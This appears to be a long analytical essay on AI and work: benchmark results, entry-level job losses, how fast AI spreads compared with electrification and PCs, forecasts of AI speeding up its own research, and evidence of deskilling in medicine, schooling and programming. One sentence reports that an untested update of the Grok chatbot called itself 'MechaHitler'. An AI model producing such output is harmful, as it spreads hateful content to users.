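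These results understate how much work AI can replace, for two reasons. First, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will keep failing the tasks that remain. Second, people can lose their jobs even when AI's work falls short of the standard. If one experienced analyst can correct five AI drafts in the time it takes to write one, an employer may stop hiring the juniors who used to write them.

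The results are similar for freelance work outside research. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or video animation, at least as well as a paid professional did. The best system scored 2.5% when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than Mollick's. Claude Fable 5 still fell short on five projects in six, but its score was more than six times the first leader's.

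### What the payrolls show

AI's effect on total employment has so far been hard to see. In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 than it did when the internet was spreading, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' use of chatbots to administrative records and could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after adoption. But neither study would easily detect employers who kept their existing staff and hired fewer beginners.

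In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on millions of American workers up to June 2026, and sorted occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. They found no widespread job loss across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations, such as software engineering and customer service, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

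The 19% compares these young people's employment with that of their less exposed peers, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of them have lost their jobs to AI. If both groups had started at 100 and their peers' employment had grown to 110, theirs would be at about 89. The gap was about 15% in July 2025 and comes mainly from employers hiring less rather than dismissing people, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the revised study.

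Critics have suggested that rising interest rates caused the gap, because technology firms that had borrowed cheaply stopped expanding in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had tried to account for such explanations in their November 2025 version by comparing workers within the same firm. A firm in financial trouble should cut its exposed and unexposed junior jobs alike, yet the exposed ones still fell by 16% relative to the others. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping people do it. Their follow-up, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), argues that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because expensive credit might lead a firm to postpone new software while keeping its receptionists.

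The August 2026 revision adds reasons for caution, which Huxiu's article lists. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widespread. It is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. With improved data, the results also depend more on how the researchers account for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, either in absolute terms or relative to the other groups. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader measure showed no significant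 rise over time either.

Both findings could be true. A graduate who hoped to write software but now works in a café counts as employed in the household survey, while ADP's records show one fewer programmer. If that graduate soon finds a career as good as the lost one, the mechanism that protected workers in the past is still working, but neither study followed individuals long enough to show whether this happens. The pattern is also the reverse of the one among telephone operators, where established workers suffered and young people adapted. AI seems so far to have spared experienced workers, but there will be experienced workers in the future only if employers hire beginners now.

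### New firms and missing evidence

If new work is forming, it may be in firms too young to show up clearly in payroll statistics. Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang argue that this happened with computers. Between 1982 and 1998, newly founded American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about a million. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later provided 42% of payroll jobs. Part of this contrast is arithmetic, since a firm in its first year has no jobs to lose. Esposito and Zhang also accept that the figures alone don't show that computers caused the hiring. In the industries most open to automation, existing firms clearly fell behind in the early 1980s. New firms there may have made up the difference later, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm it.

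In one model, AI reduces the labour that existing products need and also makes new products worth developing. A sudden 50% gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours never fall by more than about 0.25% and recover by the seventh year.

Esposito and Zhang compared this with job flows in 72 American industries up to March 2026. Industries with more exposure to language models had lost slightly more jobs at existing workplaces than the others, but the difference was well within the margin of error. New workplaces in those industries weren't adding more jobs either. This lack of any link fits their model if AI spreads slowly, but as they say, it is also what we would see if AI had no effect on payrolls, so it gives the model little support. They also cite two studies that found 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI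 helps founders most, though many of those firms may never hire anyone.

The model also assumes the point in dispute, that every new product needs some hours of paid human work to develop and maintain. In the model, a large increase in new products is therefore bound to create jobs. If AI could develop and maintain those products too, the recovery might not come.

Esposito and Zhang both work for micro1, a company that supplies AI developers with human experts to train and test their models. They count this training among the new work not captured in payroll data, so their employer has a commercial interest in the conclusion. They estimate that it amounts to tens of thousands of full-time jobs, which is tiny compared with the whole economy. It is also an unusual kind of new work, because much of it consists of teaching AI to do other people's jobs.

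Their most useful proposal is a measure they call the net reinstatement ratio:

paid hours in new activities ÷ paid hours that automation removed from old ones.

A ratio above one means that new work more than replaces the old. A rough calculation of the historical equivalent for the United States between 1990 and 2018 gives 1.09 if it counts occupations that shrank relative to overall employment, and 2.92 if it counts only those that shrank outright. The result depends too much on the definition to settle much, and nobody has yet measured the ratio for AI. Doing so would require job postings, records of who does which task, and an estimate of how much people would have worked without AI.

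Delays in the statistics will make the early results look worse than they are. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, if new work takes one to three years to appear in the records, a recovery that really takes about seven years can seem to take nearly twelve. But early results also come from weaker AI than employers will have later, so they could look better than later results. Monthly tracking, such as the dashboard in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), helps with the delays but not with the difference in AI capability.

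The most informative study would follow individual workers and tasks rather than employment totals. Researchers could track young people who did not get jobs in AI-exposed occupations after 2022 and check whether their pay caught up with that of slightly older graduates by age thirty. They could also identify tasks that first appeared in job postings in a given year and measure, a few years later, how much of that work people did and what it paid. If people's share fell with each new batch of tasks, the process by which new tasks replace lost work would be failing, even if unemployment stayed low.

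## Whether AI spreads too fast for people to adjust

Earlier generations usually had decades between the invention of a machine and its arrival in most workplaces. A steam mechanic could reach retirement while steam engines were still in use, a factory owner could wait until the old equipment wore out, and legislators could see what went wrong elsewhere before they wrote any rules. The claim that people will adjust to AI as they did to electricity depends on this kind of delay. That claim could fail even if everyone who loses a job to AI eventually finds another, because people who lose their trade within two years get little help from a recovery that takes fifteen.

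### Electric motors in factories

The usual example is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and David and Wright (2003) expanded on it in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of the power that drove factory machinery. By 1929, electric motors provided about 78%. Devine (1983) notes that this was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

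In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they kept most of this arrangement. Under "group drive", each motor turned a section of shafting that ran several machines. That saved too little to justify scrapping a steam plant that still worked. The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines placed in the order materials passed through them. One department could also stop for changes without halting the rest. But to get these benefits, an owner had to build a new factory or completely rearrange an old one.

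Electricity also had to become cheap. Its price fell sharply after about 1914, when large power stations and regional networks began to replace generators in individual factories. That required legal and political changes that moved control of the power companies from town governments to the states. During the investment boom of the 1920s, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Manufacturing productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but now grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright attribute this only partly to motors. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to organise work better.

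Owners waited because engines and buildings last a long time and are expensive to replace, not because anyone designed the delay to protect workers. Most firms can use a language model on the computers and networks they already have, so AI removes much of that reason to wait. But firms still need to reorganise. A firm that adds a chatbot to an unchanged procedure is doing something like group drive, and it may take years to find the equivalent of unit drive.

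People also had less than forty-five years to adjust, because much of the change in how factories worked came in the last ten. A worker whose factory was rebuilt in 1925 gained little from the decades its owner had spent hesitating.

### Shrinking delays

Electricity was not unusually slow for its time. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with newer technologies spreading faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the work to 31 technologies and finds that the average lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

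These lags measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country, so the averages partly reflect how slowly inventions reached poor countries, rather than how long workers in rich countries had to prepare. They also don't measure how much people used a technology once it arrived. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies still use technologies only 53% as intensively as rich ones. Some of the decline in lags may also be an artefact, because nobody can yet observe a forty-year lag for something invented in 2005.

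Even so, the time technologies took to spread was shrinking before generative AI appeared. The railway took about half a century, but the smartphone took much less. Societies coped with the faster spread of recent technologies, which suggests that people can adjust in much less than fifty years, at least when a technology leaves them most of their work.

### Where the clock starts

The main American evidence on how fast AI is spreading comes from a survey of working-age adults by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). They found that, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer (PC), and overall use, including at home, had grown faster than that of either the PC or the internet. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* puts overall use at nearly 40% of adults under 65 within two years,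 compared with 20% for PCs after three.

Esposito and Zhang measure from an earlier point, the first usable product. For PCs, they count from the machines of 1977, and for generative AI, from GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and that few people outside research ever used. Seven years later, in the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs. The internet had reached 42% after about the same time, while computers took sixteen years to reach 46%. Measured this way, AI is spreading about as fast as the internet did.

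Their dates also allow a comparison from two other starting points.

| Clock starts at | Years until 46% of workers used a computer | Years until 45% used generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical breakthrough (microprocessor, 1971; AlexNet, 2012) | 22 | 13.5 |
| First usable product (first PCs, 1977; GPT-2, 2019) | 16 | 7 |
| Product that became the standard (IBM PC, 1981; ChatGPT, 2022) | 12 | 3.5 |

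AlexNet was an image-recognition program whose success persuaded many researchers to take up the methods behind today's AI. Depending on the starting point, AI has spread between 1.6 and 3.4 times as fast as the computer. The last row is the most relevant to adjustment, because hardly any office workers retrained in response to AlexNet or GPT-2, so in practice people's time to prepare began with ChatGPT.

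Narayanan and Kapoor object that it is unfair to compare how fast people adopted PCs and chatbots, because a PC was expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. The difference in cost matters when judging which invention people wanted more. It doesn't weaken the concern about speed, because low cost is one of the reasons people have less time to adjust to AI.

### Users and hours

The largest numbers in this debate are counts of users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026. PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the figures can't be added together.

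Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor call a popular chart of this comparison the most misleading of all. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are useless until your friends join, and Netflix began with few titles and required a subscription. Threads, a social network that launched to Instagram's existing users, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT and then disappointed. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, which suggested it had run out of curious early adopters. That slowdown didn't last, since OpenAI's latest count is six times as high.

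Their better point is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new ability in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, but it changes little until they use it for something that matters. For example, almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

Measuring AI use in hours gives a very different picture from counting users. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the survey by Bick and his co-authors, shows the following changes for American workers.

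| | Third quarter 2024 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which they used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved, by their own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |

A saving of 2.2%, averaged over everyone with a job, is about 53 minutes in a forty-hour week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that for more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do them use AI, but for fewer than 3% of tasks do at least half use it. The St. Louis Fed also found that Americans spent 5.2% of their work hours using AI in early 2026, about twice the share in Britain and more than three times the share in Germany.

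How soon AI will assist most work depends on how we extend these figures. If the share of hours keeps rising by about 1.3 percentage points a year, AI will assist half of all work in about 35 years, which is close to the pace of electrification. If the share keeps growing at the same percentage rate, AI will reach that level in a little over eight years. With less than two years of data, we can't tell which to expect.

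Hours may also become a worse measure as AI improves, because they record how long people spend using AI, not how much work it does. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task on its own, might complete a day's work after five minutes of instructions, and the survey could count that as five minutes.

Surveys of businesses give lower figures for AI adoption than surveys of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a San Francisco Fed note by Jeffrey Allen (2026), put adoption at about 41% of workers in November 2025 and about 18% of firms at the end of that year. By October 2026, the Census Bureau's figure for firms was 24%. That is more than six times its figure of 3.7% for September 2023, but part of the increase comes from a change in the survey question. The bureau at first asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and 10% said yes in October 2025. A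 month later it asked about AI use in any part of the business, and 17% said yes.

The difference between firms and workers could mean that employees are using AI without waiting for their employers. It could also arise because most firms are small and the survey counts a bakery and a national bank as one firm each.

### Cautious institutions and bold users

Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why AI spreads slowly depends on institutions that refuse, delay or correct its use. In an earlier study, they listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, although far more powerful ones existed. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to caution about safety, because it is hard to test a complicated model for every situation that might arise.

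The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes only from the most careful users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Courts may avoid modern AI in sentencing, but one survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In July 2025 the social-media site X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and people kept asking it for facts. On this view, AI gets around institutional barriers because it works roughly like a human assistant. A lawyer can ask a chatbot a question, just as they would ask a paralegal, without a committee or new equipment.

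The two sides cite very different figures for how much doctors use AI now. The AI Futures Project relies on the study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI in some way, often to transcribe notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Different questions and samples may explain part of this gap, but until someone explains the rest, neither figure can settle how much doctors rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that asking for a second opinion is sensible, because even an unreliable assistant can catch errors, and that malpractice law still punishes a doctor who simply does what the assistant says.

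Organizations can adopt AI at their own pace only if they can carry on as before while others use it. A hospital can wait and learn from the mistake if another hospital across town adopts a bad diagnostic system. But when a software firm doubles its output with AI, its competitors may have to follow within months, just as owners of old factories had to compete with fully electrified ones in the 1920s. Attackers can use AI without anyone's permission. Caution therefore gives everyone more time only where a regulator, insurer or court can also stop the boldest users.

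Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI has removed one source of delay. When people first heard of the internet, many couldn't afford a computer, so they tried it at work or at a friend's house. By the time prices fell they had some practice, and they learned more as connections improved and websites multiplied. A new AI feature reaches everybody at once, and people have to keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this speeds up diffusion only slightly, because people and organisations still change their habits slowly. But people lose a period of learning at their own pace, which was part of what protected them when earlier technologies spread.

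### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project's case rests mainly on three groups of users: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies matter most because they can use AI to build better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They also avoid most of the obstacles that slow a hospital, because law and custom barely restrict how they do research and their staff are already experts. The project expects recursive self-improvement to produce systems within two to ten years that can overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by helping to reduce bureaucracy.

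Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, and that much of its progress depends on real-world experience. Self-driving cars took over two decades because each version had to be safe enough to drive on real roads and collect data for the next. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the obstacle must be AI's inefficient learning, which could change. But teenagers have had sixteen years of seeing and moving before their first lesson. Even a system that learned to drive in an afternoon would have to drive many miles to show that it rarely kills anyone. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also contrasts the two views on how much progress depends on feedback from real users.

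Both sides expect AI's role in research to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project points out that gradual growth can still be very fast, just as Mount Everest's slope is continuous but too steep to ski down. Whether research speeds up depends on how much faster each generation of AI makes the work and how much harder the next generation is to build. Suppose one generation takes twelve months to build. If each generation makes research 50% faster and the next needs 30% more work, the following ones take about 10.4, 9.0 and 7.8 months. If each makes research 30% faster and the next needs 50% more work, they take about 13.8, 16.0 and 18.4 months, even though AI is doing more of the research every year.

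OpenAI has published figures relevant to the first of these rates. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

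Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had measured its own progress and found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Then in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, told an interviewer that self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

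OpenAI's figures are compatible with Google DeepMind's October report, because completing more tasks may not speed up a project much. Suppose researchers spend half of a project working and half waiting for experiments to run. If agents did 46% of the researchers' work instantly, the project would take 77% as long, so research would go about 30% faster. The gain would be smaller if people had to check everything the agents did. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the October report. The company may have changed its mind as newer results came in, or an executive may have spoken more loosely than the people who compiled the index. The index is better evidence than the interview until Google DeepMind publishes figures that show an acceleration.

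Software development outside the AI companies shows a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted such a gap because earlier technologies had already sped up much of the work that AI now does, and the remaining work is often slow for other reasons. Still, 30% more releases is a large effect, and agents that could also test and market software would narrow the gap.

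Self-improvement could still speed up. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete doubled in seven months. A company could also automate most of its research before its overall pace changed much, because the remaining steps that need people would limit it. The pace could then jump when AI took over those steps too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement is not central to their disagreement with the AI Futures Project, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it.

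### What speed alone can defeat

Esposito and Zhang simulated a 50% gain in AI's efficiency arriving either all at once or over seven years, which gives a rough idea of how much speed alone matters.

| | All at once | Over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in paid hours | 4.6% | 0.23% |
| Fall in real wages | 9.2% at first | 0.1% at most |
| Paid hours recover after | 3.0 years | 6.8 years |
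| Paid hours after fifteen years | 0.32% above the starting path | 0.32% above the starting path |

If existing businesses are slow to expand, spreading the gain over two years would limit the fall in hours to between 1.1% and 1.9%, so even a short delay prevents most of the damage. But the delay makes no difference to paid hours fifteen years later, which depend on how much AI improves, whether new products need human work, and how far people choose to work less as they grow richer. If that last effect is stronger than the main version of the model assumes, paid hours are still 0.52% below the starting path after fifteen years. The model assumes that human work will still be needed, so someone who thinks displaced workers will never recover has to dispute that assumption, not just point to the speed of AI.

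The model leaves out much of the harm a fast transition can do. Its workers don't lose their houses or give up looking for work, as many of AT&T's telephone operators did. A student who began a four-year degree in the autumn of 2022 chose it before ChatGPT existed and graduated into a different job market. Laws take years to pass, and voters who lose their livelihoods in the meantime may not wait patiently for the economy to adjust. So speed alone can make the claim that people will adjust without great hardship false, even if the economy ends up in the same place as it would have after a slower transition.

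That conclusion applies to a change that eventually slows down. If a trade takes three years to learn and AI takes ten years to take it over, a worker has seven years to earn a living from it. If AI takes over each new trade within two years, the worker never finishes training in time. Economies have absorbed fast changes before, but they had time to settle between them. AI that improved itself at an accelerating rate might not allow that time.

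## Whether relying on AI erodes human skill

Workers who keep their jobs can still forget how to do them without AI, and beginners who start with AI may never learn. Defenders of the track-record argument answer that people once raised the same worry about writing, calculators and satellite navigation. Each of those tools took over part of a task, such as remembering, multiplying or finding the way, which protected skill because people still did the reasoning around it. Many then spent the time they saved on harder work.

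### What earlier tools took over

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, because they will stop exercising their memories, and that it will make them seem wise when they are not. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, treat this as the first in a long series of similar alarms, and think that people and institutions adapted well enough to prove each one wrong.

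Socrates was probably right that writing would weaken memory. Greek performers recited epic poems from memory for a living, and hardly anyone could do so now. The loss stopped mattering because books preserve poems more accurately than performers do. His other prediction, that readers would mistake having read something for understanding it, is harder to dismiss because people do make that mistake. Teachers still set exams and ask pupils to explain things in their own words, partly to catch it. Writing turned out well because people no longer needed to memorize long texts and schools worked to protect understanding.

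The evidence on calculators is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skill at both calculation and problem solving. The older review, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, found one exception. Sustained calculator use held back the basic skills of average pupils in the fourth grade, when American children are about nine and still learning arithmetic. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review found clear gains when pupils could also use calculators in the test, and mixed results but no harm when they couldn't. In most of these studies teachers added calculators to ordinary mathematics lessons, so the studies don't measure what happens when a child uses a calculator instead of having those lessons.

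The record of satellite navigation is less comfortable. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers who had relied on it more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way, and that heavier users declined more steeply over three years. But only 13 of their 50 drivers returned for the second test. Broader fears about digital technology have less support. Margondai and colleagues note that parts of a famous experiment, in which people remembered less when they expected to be able to look things up, have repeatedly failed to replicate. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. (People whose minds are failing may also give up their computers, so this doesn't show that computers protect anyone.)

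Airline pilots are a closer precedent for AI, because their old skill still matters. In 2014 Stephen Casner and three colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

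Airlines couldn't let those skills go, because an autopilot tends to return control to the crew when something has already gone wrong. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. It also issued a rule requiring them, from 2019, to train pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and to fly by hand without a reliable speed reading. The rule restored some of the practice that automation had removed. Aviation could do this because it had a regulator, good simulators and a habit of investigating every crash, none of which most offices have.

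### Losing a skill

AI could damage human skill in three ways. An expert may lose a skill through disuse, a beginner may never acquire it, and either may become unable to tell when the machine is wrong. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the expert's loss as the most visible of the three and in principle the easiest to repair. A decline shows up because the doctor once passed the assessments, and the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced.

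The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it once they were used to it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

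The doctors may have looked less carefully because they had come to expect help. But they were also much busier. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Nobody recorded how long each examination took. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate. It isn't clear from the study whether AI made up only about half of what the doctors had lost, or whether something else, such as the workload, reduced detection on every day.

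*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors had lost skill in this way. A longer trial has since failed to find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

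| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is consistent with a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish study reported, although the two studies counted slightly different things. The less experienced doctors had up to two more years of practice by the end, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

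Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also have kept their skill because they never relied on AI, which hadn't helped them find more growths. A temporary loss would still matter if the system broke down, but the evidence that AI permanently erodes experts' skill is thin.

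### Never acquiring a skill

Beginners have more to lose from relying on AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. It took place over four ninety-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised mathematics with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers.

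GPT Base raised pupils' performance in practice by 48%. In the unaided exam that followed, the pupils who had used it did 17% worse than those who had practised with textbooks. They had used the chatbot as a "crutch". GPT Tutor raised practice performance even more, and most of the harm disappeared, but its users did no better in the exam than the textbook group.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in adults doing fractions online. In their first experiment, people who had just lost access to AI solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% for people who never had it. The rule for excluding participants probably exaggerated that gap, because AI helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. In the second experiment, which tested everyone beforehand, the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.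 People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so this was hardly a loss of skill. The people without AI had just worked through eleven problems themselves, and many of the others had not. In the short run, using AI reduces people's practice and perhaps their patience, but these experiments were too brief to show whether that adds up over years.

Other experiments have found that AI helps students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI averaged 63.5% on a test taken without it, compared with 56.3% for the rest. A week later the averages were 53.9% and 50.0%. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*,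 also found that an AI tutor raised university students' test results. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first, so restrictions don't always help.

Differences in study time may partly explain the conflicting results. What a student learns depends on how long they study and how much they learn per hour. Contractor and Reyes fixed the time, and the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading. At home, a student can let AI finish the assignment and then stop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both study time and the knowledge that studying builds. If AI raised learning per hour by 15% but led a student to study 30% less, they would learn about 20% less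 overall. The subject may matter too, since a good explanation probably helps someone reading about gene editing more than someone who needs to practise algebra.

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. As evidence of longer-lasting effects, Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by André Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework still did worse afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports on a four-week study in which people made better judgments with AI, but the judgments they made before consulting it didn't improve. That study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the lack of improvement.

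Experienced people seem to gain skill from using AI more reliably. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study in which senior patent lawyers wrote better without help after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. There are exceptions. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated adults kept some of their gains after they stopped using AI. But the follow-up questions were about the task they had just finished, so they may have remembered the answers without learning how to do a similar task.

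Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of how people use AI mostly show them applying expertise they already have, and don't show whether they are acquiring more. Learning also matters for jobs. Displaced workers recovered in the past because they or their children could learn new work. If AI made learning less common, that recovery would be weaker, even in trades where employers still wanted people.

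### Losing the ability to check

Someone who has forgotten long division still gets the right answer from a calculator, because calculators almost never make mistakes. AI still makes mistakes, as Epoch AI's tests showed, and they often look as polished as its correct answers. As long as this is true, a person who can't recognise a bad answer will act on it without knowing they need help.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this most directly. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen through a fellowship, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The largest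 gap in quiz scores was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. That makes sense, because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Watching recordings of their screens, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI generate code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
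| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. These groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the better ones may have preferred to ask questions. The quiz also came right after the task. Still, the programmers who relied on AI to correct errors scored lowest, and they would most need to notice an error it had missed.

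In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that former manual operators were supervising automated plants, and that the plants were "riding on their skills", as *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her. She saw a long-term danger because later operators would never have run the plant by hand. A software firm may be in the same position today if its senior engineers learned to program before AI and now review the code it writes.

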